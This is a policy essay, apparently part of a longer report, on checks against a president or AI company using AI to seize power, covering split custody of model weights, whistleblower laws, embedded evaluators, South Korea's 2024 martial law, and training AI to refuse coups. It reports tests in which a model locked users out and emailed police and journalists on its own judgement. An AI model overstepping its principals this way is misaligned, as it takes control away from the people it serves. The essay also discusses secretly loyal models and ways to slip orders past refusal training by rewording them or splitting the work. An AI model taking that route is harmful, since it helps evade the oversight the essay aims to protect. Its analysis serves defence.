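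These foreigners have less power than the ceremony suggests. The recovery holders have shares of a secret, but IANA needs those shares only after a disaster. The officers, who attend the regular ceremonies, have only keys to metal boxes. Everything needed to activate the devices is inside the building, and the published policy sets the same PIN, 11223344, for every card. If the officers cannot come in time, IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) instructs the staff to film the event and drill the boxes open. If neither site is accessible, the staff can create a temporary new key elsewhere.

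A US government that took over one of the sites could do the same. The officers could not stop it, but they could tell the world that something was wrong. In APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), one of the holders describes their job largely as witnessing the process and maintaining public trust in it.

This is a sensible design for the internet, where losing use of the key might do more harm than misuse that everyone could see. It has also been reliable, and IANA (2026) announced the sixteenth consecutive audit without a problem. On 11 October 2026, ICANN switched to a new root key for the second time. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, reports that the switch went as planned, although ICANN was still looking into reports of affected systems.

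Someone who stole the root key could sign false entries in the address system and might send a bank's customers to a fake website. The thief would also need a way to deliver the false entries to people's computers, and the separate certificates that protect most websites would often expose the trick. ICANN could replace the key once it discovered the theft, but nobody can disable stolen copies of model weights.

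The root key is also much easier to protect while in use. A small device can sign a short file a few times a year without the key leaving it, whereas a large model runs continuously on thousands of chips. The ceremonies show that people from rival countries can share custody for 16 years without serious trouble, but they provide little evidence that such people could stop a government that controlled the building.

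### Who should hold the shares

The mathematics is the same whether a judge in Ohio or a minister in Tokyo holds a share, but the ways a president could get the share and the reasons its holder might refuse a legitimate request are different.

| Holder | What a president could do | Why the holder might refuse a legitimate request |
|---|---|---|
| Executive agency | Order its head to hand over the share, or appoint someone who will | Bureaucratic rivalry |
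| American company | Threaten its contracts or use emergency economic powers | Commercial advantage |
| Federal judge | Send agents to seize the share, but not dismiss the judge | Legal doubts or slow procedure |
| State governor | Send federal agents or troops, but not dismiss the governor | Party politics |
| Allied government | Threaten trade or military protection, or try to steal the share | Concessions on trade or defence |

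An American company would be an especially weak holder because the executive could threaten it with the Defense Production Act, as it threatened Anthropic. Experts disagree, however, about how far the executive could use that law without Congress or the courts (Hastings-Woodhouse 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*).

Judges and governors are harder to remove, but federal agents could reach all of them in one night. Shares that let members of Congress block the use of a government model might also be unconstitutional. In 1991 the Supreme Court struck down a board of legislators that could veto decisions about Washington's airports, because Congress may not take part in running the executive's programmes.

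The best argument for including foreign governments is that American police have no authority over them. But Britain's experience in 1947 shows how much pressure an American government can put on an ally without using the police. A president who needed the cooperation of five allies could offer each of them early access to new models or a better trade agreement.

The weights would be harder to seize if unlocking them required both groups. The dealer could split the key into two pieces that are useless apart, share one among five American judges and governors so that any three could recover it, and share the other among the eight allies so that any five could. A president would then need both three Americans and five allied governments, so neither arresting every American holder nor winning over the allies would be enough by itself. The drawback is that either group could block legitimate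 use of the model.

### Lost keys and deadlock

In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), whose members include many leading cryptographers, could not decrypt the result of its election because one of its trustees, Moti Yung, had lost his part of the key. The key was split among three trustees, and the system needed all three parts. The association called the loss "an honest but unfortunate human mistake", as quoted in Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. Members had to vote again over the following month (IACR, 2025). heise online's *WTF* reports that the association now requires only two of the three parts.

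A threshold below the total makes such accidents much less dangerous. If each of nine holders has a 5% chance of losing a share, and the losses are independent, a rule that requires all nine shares fails 37% of the time. A rule that requires six fails about once in 1,500. The holders can also test their shares regularly and replace lost ones while enough remain, as IANA does with its yearly check on the recovery cards.

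Deliberate refusal is a bigger danger because four allies might refuse together. Suppose China attacks Taiwan and the United States needs to move the model to new machines after a cyberattack. Four allies that feared being drawn into the war could withhold their shares. An ally might also falsely claim to have lost its share, which would be hard to disprove.

Even willing holders might be too slow. IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles* says holders should be able to reach an emergency ceremony about 48 to 72 hours after it is called. Governments could approve a request electronically in minutes, but their leaders would need longer to decide whether the emergency was real.

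If split custody had an emergency override, a president planning to seize power would use it. He would have a strong incentive to declare an emergency, and secrecy would make his claim hard to check.

A safer design would let already approved machines keep working for a fixed period, such as 30 days, but require the holders' consent to move the weights or change the model. A disagreement would then leave the country with its existing AI instead of none. Similarly, when IANA expects travel or access problems, it signs approvals further ahead than usual. But a longer period gives a usurper more time to use the machines he has seized. The founders would have to choose the period before knowing whether they would face a war or a coup.

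### Verdict

Split custody would reliably keep a president from opening stored weights without the required holders' consent. At least with current chips, it would probably not stop him from using the model once it was running on American machines he controlled. Keys held abroad would be much harder for him to seize than keys held domestically, and better hardware could make the foreign holders' consent matter after deployment too. Even then, he could train a replacement, so the most likely benefit is delay.

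The scheme is stronger against a company acting alone, and needs fewer foreign holders, because the executive could help protect the sites and would not want to release the weights. It has to start before training, and it would not reveal a secret loyalty in a model that the holders had agreed to unlock. If the company helped the president, it could give him a copy made during training, so splitting custody would not keep the weights from him.

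## Whistleblowers and outside evaluators inside AI companies

Allied governments, Congress, the courts and rival companies can act against a plot only if they know about it. An engineer who finds evidence of a secret loyalty and reports it to someone with the power to act could prompt all of them to respond.

Whistleblowers have previously supplied the proof that others needed to sue. In June 2013, four months after the *Clapper* plaintiffs lost for lack of proof, Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, gave journalists a secret court order showing that the agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. The American Civil Liberties Union was a customer of the phone company named in the order, so it could sue. In 2015 an appeals court held that the law did not authorise the programme, and Congress ended it. Snowden has lived in Russia since 2013 and faces charges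 under the Espionage Act.

### California's law and the federal bill

The United States has no general law protecting whistleblowers in private companies. In September 2025, California passed SB 53, which protects whistleblowers at AI companies, and Senator Chuck Grassley has proposed a federal law for them, S. 1792. The table compares the California law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), with Grassley's bill as introduced, the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

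| | SB 53 (California) | S. 1792 (federal) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can report | Employees responsible for managing the risk of serious incidents can report dangers; any employee can report a violation of the law | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
| What they can report | A danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk", or a violation of the law | A violation of federal law involving AI, a company's failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger", or a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI |
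| To whom | California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to deal with the problem | A regulator, law enforcement, any member of Congress, a manager, or a colleague with authority to deal with the problem |
| Remedies | Court orders against retaliation, damages and legal fees; fines of up to $10,000 | Reinstatement, double back pay with interest, damages and legal costs |
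| Status | In force since January 2026 | Not passed |

Suppose an engineer discovers that the chief executive has ordered staff to make the company's AI model secretly loyal to him. This might not count as a catastrophic risk under SB 53. The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The AI must also help make a weapon of mass destruction, commit a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's or user's control. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, points out that the definition excludes attacks that a human directs an AI to commit, however large. A model that secretly obeys the chief executive may not have escaped its developer's control either, because he runs the company that developed it.

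The engineer would be safer reporting a broken law. SB 53 forbids large developers from making misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, and any employee can report a violation. But training a secret loyalty may not break any law by itself. Even if the engineer reports a catastrophic risk, LawAI notes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene unless somebody has broken the law.

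S. 1792 suits the case better because a loyalty that could spread into weapons would be a danger to national security, and the engineer could take the evidence to any member of Congress. The bill's weak point is the phrase "failure to appropriately respond". *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) recommends deleting it because an employer could cite any response, however cosmetic, to argue that the whistleblower has no protection. For example, a plotting chief executive could open an inquiry, put a friend in charge of it and then sue the engineer for going outside the company.

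SB 53 requires large developers to let the employees responsible for managing serious risks report anonymously within the company, and to share those reports with directors and officers every quarter. Developers need not share a report with an officer it accuses. The directors could therefore learn of a plot by the chief executive before he knew that anyone had reported it, unless the staff who handled the reports warned him.

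Grassley's bill went to the Senate's health and labour committee in May 2025, and 22 organisations urged the committee to back it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text in June 2026 as an amendment to the still unfinished defence bill.

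### How California's protection shrank

Early drafts of SB 53 protected any employee, contractor, officer or board member. Between 2 and 5 September 2025, days before the final votes, legislators amended the bill to limit the new protection to employees in safety roles and exclude risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". According to a California State Assembly committee's analysis, they narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns".

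The San Francisco Public Press, a local news organisation, compared SB 53 with federal laws for aviation, railways and cars, and found that it protected fewer workers in narrower circumstances than any of them. Its reporter asked the law's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, why he had accepted the changes to the bill. Wiener said he could not recall the details, and his office declined to say who had been involved. He defended the law as a bold step because it protects people who report dangerous practices that may be legal. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, said that if too many people had these protections, some would use them unfairly, and that the sponsors took seriously the companies' wish to protect trade secrets.

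SB 53 protects employees in safety roles who report a catastrophe before it happens, if they reasonably believe it is likely. The Public Press therefore went too far in reporting that the law mostly protects people only after harm has occurred. LawAI thinks courts might read "safety role" broadly enough to include much of a company's staff, such as everyone who works on information security.

Dropping contractors from the protections is harder to defend. AI companies often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour, so a contractor could easily be the person who notices something strange. Gandhi's worry about trade secrets is a good reason to restrict where people can take their evidence, but a weaker reason to deny protection to someone who takes it confidentially to the attorney general.

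### Kokotajlo's two million dollars

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, left the company in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would handle AGI responsibly. OpenAI asked him to sign an agreement never to criticise it. He refused, even though he stood to lose shares he had already earned, worth nearly $2 million.

William Saunders, another former OpenAI researcher, told a Senate hearing that employees who signed also had to hide the agreement's existence. The public therefore could not tell whether a former employee's silence was due to an agreement. After journalists reported on the agreements, OpenAI backed down and Kokotajlo kept his shares. That June he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them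 because many of the risks they feared came from conduct that was not yet illegal.

Kokotajlo risked the money just to keep his right to speak, and he knew of no secret plot. An engineer who suspects one might have to take the same risk on much weaker evidence, such as a few odd training files and a manager who won't discuss them.

S. 1792 and SB 53 would only partly reduce the cost of reporting. S. 1792 would stop companies from using contracts to take away employees' rights to report, but it does not mention shares, and Gitau and colleagues say the case law on unvested shares is unsettled. The Public Press notes that SB 53 does not address the loss of shares either. Both texts make retaliation easier to prove. The employee has to show only that reporting contributed to the punishment, and the company must then prove that it would have acted the same way without the report.

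### Reporting on the president

Whistleblowers have much weaker protection when the person they suspect of wrongdoing is the president. SB 53 excludes lawful federal activity and does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a company's federal contract. Under S. 1792, an employee who suffers retaliation must first complain to the secretary of labor, a member of the president's cabinet, and can sue only if the secretary issues no final decision within 180 days. The bill also does not protect employees' immigration status, according to Gitau and colleagues. Many AI researchers are foreign nationals, and the executive branch decides whether they can stay in the country.

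S. 1792 protects only "lawful" acts of reporting, so an engineer who knew classified facts could not simply tell any official or member of Congress. Intelligence employees and contractors have a separate route, which works as follows:

1. The employee gives the complaint to an inspector general.
2. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether it is credible.
3. If it is, the inspector general sends it to the head of the agency, or to the director of national intelligence.
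4. That official has seven days to pass it to the intelligence committees in Congress.

If the inspector general does not pass the complaint on, the employee can approach the committees, but must first tell the inspector general and follow the agency head's instructions on how to do so securely. The president appoints most of these officials and can dismiss them.

In 2019 an intelligence officer used this route to file a complaint about a president. In a phone call on 25 July, Donald Trump had asked Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, to investigate Joe Biden, a likely opponent in the next election, while the White House was holding back almost $400 million in military aid to Ukraine. The officer heard about the call from colleagues and filed the complaint on 12 August. The inspector general, Michael Atkinson, judged it credible and urgent and sent it to the acting director of national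 intelligence, Joseph Maguire, on 26 August.

Maguire did not pass the complaint on within seven days. He consulted the White House and the Justice Department, whose lawyers decided that it did not meet the legal definition of an "urgent concern" because it did not involve an intelligence activity under Maguire's authority. On 9 September Atkinson told the committees that a complaint existed, but not what it was about. The White House released the aid two days later. After press reports, a subpoena and a unanimous Senate resolution, the committees received the complaint on 25 September, 44 days after the officer filed it.

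The House impeached Trump in December, and the Senate acquitted him in February 2020. Two days later, he removed Lieutenant Colonel Alexander Vindman, who had testified about the call, from the White House staff and recalled another witness, Gordon Sondland, the ambassador to the European Union. In April he dismissed Atkinson. The officer remained officially anonymous, but Trump demanded to know who it was and said whoever had supplied the information was "close to a spy".

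The complaint started an investigation and probably helped get the aid released. It succeeded partly because Atkinson was willing to tell Congress that his superior was withholding something. Congress later gave the inspector general sole authority within the executive branch to decide what counts as urgent, which closes the gap the Justice Department used. But a president who expected trouble could first put a loyalist in Atkinson's job, which is easy to imagine after Trump's mass dismissal of inspectors general in 2025.

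Staff at AI companies working on secret military programmes also need the Pentagon's approval before giving Congress material about those programmes. A bill to protect federal contractors' staff would help a little. FEDmanager's *Congress Approves Expanded Whistleblower Protections for Federal Contractors* reports that both chambers passed versions of it in 2026. The bill would protect workers who refuse to break the law and make clear that officials have no authority to ask a contractor to punish a whistleblower. But the House version leaves out intelligence contractors, and Congress has yet to agree on a final text. On 30 November a quorum objection delayed a bipartisan bill on the subject, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill* (2026).

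Meanwhile, the executive branch may be moving the other way. Wagner (2026), in *Bill would let federal whistleblowers sue if disciplined over violating NDAs*, reports that the administration was considering a drastic expansion of non-disclosure agreements for federal staff. Virginia Democrats responded with a bill to let whistleblowers sue if their agencies punished them for breaking such agreements.

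### Could anyone lawfully tell an ally?

An employee who distrusted every American channel and gave classified information to an ally such as Britain or Japan would almost certainly be committing a crime. The Espionage Act forbids giving defence secrets to a foreign government to help that government, even if the United States suffers no harm. In *Gorin v. United States* (1941), the Supreme Court held that the Act makes no distinction between friendly and hostile countries. Jonathan Pollard, a US Navy analyst who passed documents to Israel, received a life sentence in 1987 and served 30 years.

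The president or the head of an agency can authorise federal employees to share secrets with an ally, but that does not help someone reporting on the president. Congress could give someone else that authority. Under a treaty like MacAskill's, it could let staff tell allied inspectors certain facts, such as whose orders a model prioritises. Having allied staff work inside the project would be better still, because the allies would not have to rely on an American willing to risk prison. The executive's lawyers would probably object that the Constitution gives the president control of military secrets.

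The law is less clear about company secrets that are not classified. S. 1792 lets people report to "a regulatory or law enforcement agency" without saying that the agency must be American, but a court would probably read it as meaning only American agencies. Federal law protects people who reveal trade secrets in confidence to American officials to report a crime, but not people who reveal them to foreign officials. British law protects some reports of danger or crime to British regulators, which gives employees in an American company's London office another option. Those employees might not see the relevant work, but a company that trains its models across several countries would find it harder to keep every possible witness under American law.

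### Fewer people to notice

In a large company with human researchers, many people can discover a plot by accident. Suppose each person who sees the evidence has a 5% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If a hundred people see it, the chance that somebody reports it is over 99%. With ten people it is 40%, and with three it is 14%. The real figure for three people might be lower, because a plotter would choose them for their loyalty and could make them very rich.

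Once AI systems do the research, a chief executive might need only those three people. The work would no longer require other employees to label the training data, employees who might also question a training run started at midnight or hear about it from colleagues.

Automation could also help an investigator. AI agents can record every instruction they receive, so one person with access to the complete records might learn more than a hundred engineers who each saw a small part of the work. This only helps if the chief executive cannot delete the records or decide who reads them.

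### Evaluators with a desk inside

Outside evaluators could replace some of the missing witnesses. Until late 2026, they mostly worked with what the companies sent them. OpenAI says it has given outside teams early versions of its models to test since GPT-4. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI for dangerous capabilities, saw more when it reviewed Anthropic's own risk assessments. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on a draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages missing from a public report. But METR still relied on Anthropic to choose the documents and answer honestly.

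Anthropic went further in October 2026, when it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. It compared the six to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto the METR employees' reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

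In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

The right to publish is valuable because it lets evaluators inform the public without first persuading a regulator or a committee to act. Evaluators are also less likely than employees to lose a fortune in shares. But six people cannot read everything a company's AI agents produce, and they need to be looking for the right thing. The review of Anthropic's report concerned the danger of AI automating research, whereas finding a secret loyalty would mean searching training records for signs of tampering. If OpenAI's agreed scope did not include those records, its four assessors might all miss the loyalty.

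Bank examiners work for the government, and a bank cannot ask them to leave, whereas METR is at Anthropic because the company invited it. Congress could require AI companies to admit examiners, which would be a stronger check on a company's chief executive. But examiners who worked for the executive branch would be a weaker check on the president than a private group that can publish what it finds. A law could avoid this by requiring companies to admit independent evaluators whom neither the company nor the executive branch could choose alone.

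Outside evaluators have little legal protection. LawAI says that SB 53 does not protect them from retaliation. Gitau and colleagues point out that S. 1792 might not either, since an evaluator's employee has no employment contract with the AI company. They want the bill to protect anyone to whom a company gives access under a written agreement.

A president working with the company could also move the sensitive work onto classified systems. The evaluators would then need security clearances, which the executive branch grants and can withdraw. METR could still report that the company had shut it out of some of the work, and that might lead Congress to ask why.

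### AI systems that report misuse

If AI replaces the employees who would have witnessed wrongdoing, it could also report that wrongdoing. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 described tests in which the model had command-line access and instructions to act boldly. When it found evidence of serious wrongdoing, it sometimes locked users out of their systems or emailed journalists and the police. In one test it wrote to American regulators about falsified results from a drug trial.

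The drug trial was fictional, and a model that can be fooled in a test can also be fooled by a rival who plants forged documents to get an innocent person investigated. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic accepts that a model might in principle be right to report severe misconduct to outsiders after trying everything else. But it tells Claude to rule this out for now, because Claude's judgement is not yet good enough and society has no arrangements for handling such reports.

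Even a very accurate reporting system would raise many false alarms. If a company's models complete 100 million tasks a day and wrongly report one in a million, investigators would receive 100 false reports every day. They might need weeks to reach a real one. A plotter could make this worse by setting off false alarms until investigators ignored them.

A narrower system would avoid much of the trouble. The models could report only a few things, such as an instruction to hide a loyalty from auditors or to alter the record of who ordered a training run. Reports would go to the company's directors and embedded evaluators, who would check them before telling anyone else. A human would still make the accusation, and a mistaken report would lead to an afternoon's work rather than a police raid.

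This would not work if the reporting model had the secret loyalty itself. A plotter who controlled training would train it not to report the plot, so the company would need another developer's model to read the records. In military use, a model on an isolated classified network cannot contact outsiders, and the department could remove any reporting system it controlled. Under the D.C. Circuit's reading of the supply-chain law, the department might also exclude a company for training its models to report on their users.

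### Verdict

Whistleblowers are one of the few safeguards that could expose a president's plot early enough for Congress, the courts or the public to respond. But the president controls most of the lawful channels for classified information and can punish those who use them. The Ukraine complaint reached Congress because officials and journalists pressed for its release. An AI project with only a few loyal staff might produce no complaint.

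Whistleblowers and outside evaluators are a stronger safeguard against a company, because an employee can go to the state or federal government, and evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI can publish what they find. The safeguard would be stronger if the law protected contractors and evaluators and gave both access to training records. If the president and the company work together on classified systems, the best remaining safeguard may be an employee willing to break the law.

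## South Korea, December 2024: a seizure of power stopped at home

On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly, the country's parliament. The Assembly voted to end martial law about two and a half hours later, and Yoon complied before dawn. Whistleblowers can report a plot, and people ordered to carry it out can also refuse. Many South Korean soldiers stalled or disobeyed. The United States had nearly 30,000 troops in the country at the time, so the attempt tested domestic and allied checks together.

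### Six hours in Seoul

Yoon's opponents controlled the Assembly and had blocked his bills, moved to cut his budget and proposed 22 impeachments of officials. The constitution lets a president declare martial law in a war or similar emergency, but he must lift it if a majority of the Assembly's 300 members demand that. To keep martial law in force, Yoon therefore had to stop 151 members from meeting.

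| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 22:27 | Yoon declares martial law on television |
| 22:48 | The army first asks for permission to fly helicopters to the Assembly |
| 23:04 | Police block every entrance to the Assembly |
| 23:25 | The martial law commander bans all political activity, including the Assembly's |
| 23:31 | The command that controls Seoul's airspace finally lets the helicopters through |
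| 00:36 | Soldiers break windows and enter the main building |
| 00:48 | The Assembly opens its session |
| 01:02 | Members vote 190 to 0 to end martial law |
| 01:11 | Troops begin to withdraw |
| 04:26 | Yoon announces that he will lift martial law |
| 04:30 | The cabinet formally ends it |

Members got past the police by climbing the fence, some with help from bystanders. The opposition leader, Lee Jae Myung, broadcast his climb live and urged the public to come to the Assembly. Inside, staff piled furniture against the chamber doors and sprayed soldiers with fire extinguishers.

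Eighteen of the 190 members who voted came from Yoon's own party. The vote was unanimous, but the motion would have failed if the police had kept out another 40 members. It also helped that South Korea's rules gave Yoon no veto over the result, whereas an American president can veto a resolution to end a national emergency.

### Removal and trials

The Assembly's first attempt to impeach Yoon failed on 7 December because nearly all his party's members boycotted the vote. A week later 204 members voted to impeach him, four more than the required two thirds, and he lost his powers while the Constitutional Court considered the case.

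The Constitutional Court removed Yoon unanimously on 4 April 2025, 111 days after receiving the case. The delay was risky. *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading* (Hong) explains that removal needed six votes, only eight of the court's nine seats were filled, and two justices were about to retire. The delay also gave Yoon time to recover politically. *Martial Law and the Future of U.S.-ROK Relations* (Chansong Lee, 2025) notes that by January his approval had passed 40% in surveys, more than 20 points higher than before he declared martial law.

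In February 2026 a court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for insurrection. It found that he had sent troops to paralyse parliament and arrest leading politicians. Prosecutors have asked the appeal court for the death penalty (The Korea Times, *Special counsel again seeks death penalty for ex-President Yoon over martial law*, 2026). The court is due to rule on 26 January 2027 (EconoTimes, *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal*, 2026).

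The Supreme Court upheld a separate seven-year sentence for Yoon in July, as ABC News' *S. Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026) reports. On 4 December 2026 an appeal court cut another of his sentences from 30 years to 23. Prosecutors in that case accused him of sending drones over Pyongyang to provoke North Korea and create a pretext for martial law, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026).

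Judges have not upheld every charge. In November the Supreme Court confirmed Yoon's acquittal on a perjury charge (The Korea Times' *Supreme Court confirms ex-President Yoon's acquittal in perjury case* (2026)) and overturned the conviction of his former prime minister, Han Duck-soo, for aiding him (KSL's *South Korea's top court overturns charges against ex-prime minister*).

### What the United States knew, said and did

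A Pentagon spokesman said that, to his knowledge, South Korea had not told the United States about the declaration in advance (Stars and Stripes, 2024). The American ambassador, Philip Goldberg, phoned the foreign minister that night, but the minister did not answer. Chansong Lee writes that an official instead called Goldberg and read him the declaration. Asia Business Daily's *Claim of 'Cannot Work with Yoon Government' Reported to Home Country* reports that the minister later told the Assembly he had not wanted to mislead the United States while events were moving so fast.

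The American and South Korean armies have a joint command, which an American general would lead in a war. But in peacetime South Korea commands its own troops, so the general could not order them back to barracks. South Korea had not even told the Americans that it was moving about 1,500 elite soldiers.

While martial law was in force, the White House expressed "serious concern", and the Pentagon said American forces in South Korea had not changed their readiness, according to The Korea Times (2024). Asked after the Assembly's vote whether Washington expected Yoon to respect it, a State Department spokesman said that countries should follow their own laws, including in this case, but that he would not "get ahead of the process" (Rev's *State Department Press Briefing for 12/03/24* (2024)). After Yoon announced that he would back down, Secretary of State Antony Blinken welcomed the decision.

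American officials were blunter the next day. Kurt Campbell, the deputy secretary of state, told the Aspen Security Forum (2024) that Yoon had "badly misjudged", but he expected South Koreans to resolve the crisis themselves. The US defence secretary put off a visit, and the two governments postponed several meetings. On 23 December they agreed to resume the meetings in full, according to The Korea Times' *S. Korea, US agree to fully resume diplomatic, security events* (2024).

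The United States probably made little difference that night. South Koreans had forced the vote and driven the soldiers out before Washington took a clear position. American disapproval might have mattered more if Yoon had held on for weeks. He seems to have cared about that disapproval. In August 2026 prosecutors charged him with ordering officials to send distorted messages to allies, including the United States, to make martial law look legitimate, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's special counsel concludes 180-day probe into ex-President Yoon, key officials* (2026).

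South Korea's earlier history suggests that an ally can do more if it learns of a plan in time. In 1979 General Chun Doo-hwan began seizing power by moving troops under the joint command without American permission, and the United States did not stop him. In June 1987 Chun, by then president, prepared to use the army against mass protests. The American ambassador delivered a letter from President Ronald Reagan urging restraint and warned Chun against martial law. Chun called off the deployment that day, although he also had to consider doubts within the army and the 1988 Seoul Olympics.

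### How often self-coups succeed

Yoon's failure was unusual. The political scientists John Chin and Joseph Wright, who compile data on coups, estimated in December 2024 that roughly four in five self-coups succeed, compared with about half of coups against a sitting leader. A president who attempts a self-coup already commands the army and police. But the self-coup figure includes many countries with weak courts and legislatures, so it is a poor guide to the odds in South Korea or the United States.

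In three better-known cases, presidents tried to close the legislature, and the outcome followed the army's choice more closely than foreign pressure.

| President | The army | Foreign governments | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alberto Fujimori, Peru, 1992 | Supported him | The United States suspended most aid, and the region's governments pressed for elections | He allowed elections for a new congress and ruled until 2000 |
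| Jorge Serrano, Guatemala, 1993 | Supported him, then withdrew its support | The United States suspended aid and threatened trade privileges | He fell within about a week |
| Pedro Castillo, Peru, 2022 | Refused to support him | The American ambassador rejected the move at once | Congress removed him within hours |

Foreign pressure probably helped in Guatemala, where business leaders feared losing access to the American market and turned against Serrano. In Peru in 1992, foreign pressure won concessions from Fujimori but did not remove him.

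Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way reached a similar conclusion in *Competitive Authoritarianism* (2010), after comparing 35 countries that held elections but whose rulers abused their power. Western pressure worked best where a country had dense ties to the West through trade, travel, education and the media, because many people there stood to lose from isolation. It worked much less well against states that were large or strong enough to ignore it.

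The United States is the hardest country for allies to pressure in this way. South Korea relied on American troops for its defence, yet the United States learned of Yoon's attempt as it happened and left South Koreans to deal with it. Most American allies rely on the United States for their own defence, so Japan or Britain would have even less power over an American president.

But allies could have some advantages that the United States lacked in Seoul. A treaty like MacAskill's could give them formal rights, and inspectors inside an AI project might hear of a plan beforehand. A gradual self-coup would give them months to respond instead of hours, though no single event would be as clear a sign as soldiers breaking parliament's windows.

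### Soldiers who stopped for noodles

The Constitutional Court said in its verdict that the Assembly could vote so quickly because citizens resisted and because soldiers and police were "passive" in carrying out their duties. *SPECIAL NOTE* reproduces the verdict in The Korea Herald's English translation.

Officers responsible for Seoul's airspace repeatedly refused to let the helicopters in because nobody would say what the flights were for, which delayed the troops on board by 43 minutes. Without that delay, the soldiers might have broken into the building at about 23:53, almost an hour before the session opened.

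Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-geun, who commanded the special forces, testified that Yoon phoned and told him to break down the doors and drag the lawmakers out. Kwak considered the order illegal and told his troops not to enter the chamber. He also did not allow individual soldiers to carry live ammunition. Hong Jang-won, the deputy head of the intelligence service, refused to help arrest politicians. Some soldiers sent to seize the election commission's computers drove slowly, stopped at rest areas or ate noodles at a convenience store.

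Much of this evidence comes from officers who had good reason to emphasise their disobedience once the attempt had failed. Many people obeyed. The national police chief said he ignored a request to track politicians, but he ordered his officers to seal off the Assembly. Yoon also planned poorly, giving the order to clear the chamber only when members were already meeting. Still, he needed hundreds of people to act quickly without understanding why, and enough of them hesitated.

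Many of the soldiers did not know what their mission was when they set out. Commanders had told the special forces that the emergency concerned North Korea, and some soldiers learned about martial law from the news on their way. Then they encountered unarmed staff and members of parliament.

### If machines had received the orders

Automated systems that followed orders would have removed most of these delays. Software controlling the airspace could have cleared the flights in seconds, and drones could have watched the whole fence for members trying to climb it. Yoon needed to stop only 40 more members to block the vote. The defence minister wanted to locate 14 people, including the Speaker and the party leaders, and an AI system with access to phone and camera records might have found them before they reached the Assembly.

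Yoon would still have faced a hostile public the next morning, and judges and officials might have refused to cooperate. Forethought warns that AI could weaken this resistance as well, because a ruler with enough AI workers might survive strikes and civil disobedience. The ruler could eventually replace even the people who had helped him take power.

### Training AI to refuse

Forethought suggests that AI take over the reluctant soldier's role by refusing to help with coups. It wants developers to write this rule into their model specifications and government contracts. It also wants AI that does AI research to refuse to insert secret loyalties or bypass security.

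Anthropic's constitution for Claude notes that people who seized power used to need soldiers, officials and other citizens to cooperate. It asks Claude to provide a similar check by refusing to help, even if the request comes from Anthropic. One of its few absolute rules forbids helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, the armed forces or the economy.

That rule is meant for flagrant cases. A gradual self-coup would consist mostly of less obvious ones, where Claude has to judge whether someone is gaining power through a fair process, whether courts, elections and the press can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly.

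The late 2025 version of OpenAI's model specification is less direct because it has no specific ban on helping with a coup. It does rule out using the company's models for persecution, mass surveillance or eroding participation in civic life, and it bars the models from breaking the law. These rules would cover much of what Yoon tried to do.

Telling AI only to follow the law would leave it with a difficult decision. South Korea's president can declare martial law, and eight justices took 111 days to rule that Yoon had abused that power. It was much clearer that he had no authority to stop the Assembly from meeting. Developers could therefore train military AI to follow a few narrow rules, such as never blocking a legislature and never arresting its members without a warrant. An army could plan around such rules more easily than around a model's general judgments about legality, and an enemy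 would find it harder to trick the model into refusing a legitimate order.

A plotter could try to avoid the rules by dividing the work among several AI agents. One might schedule helicopters, another might locate phones, and a third might lock gates. None of these tasks would necessarily reveal the plan to close parliament. Yoon's soldiers also began with incomplete information, but they could look around and check the news. An AI system on an isolated military network might receive only the information its commander chose to give it.

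AI also lacks the variety that makes an army hard to control. Each of 240 soldiers might respond differently to an illegal order, whereas 240 copies of one model will probably respond in much the same way. They might all refuse if their training works, or all obey if someone finds wording that gets past it. A president could look for that wording by testing thousands of versions of the order in private, but if he rehearsed a coup with human soldiers, one of them might tell somebody.

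Before the government bought a military model, independent testers could give it the orders that Yoon gave, whole and in pieces. Forethought also wants a rule that no single person may direct enough military AI to stage a coup, so that a failure in one model would not be enough for a coup to succeed. Human officers could keep control of a few essential steps, such as approving flights over the capital.

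### Who can change the rules

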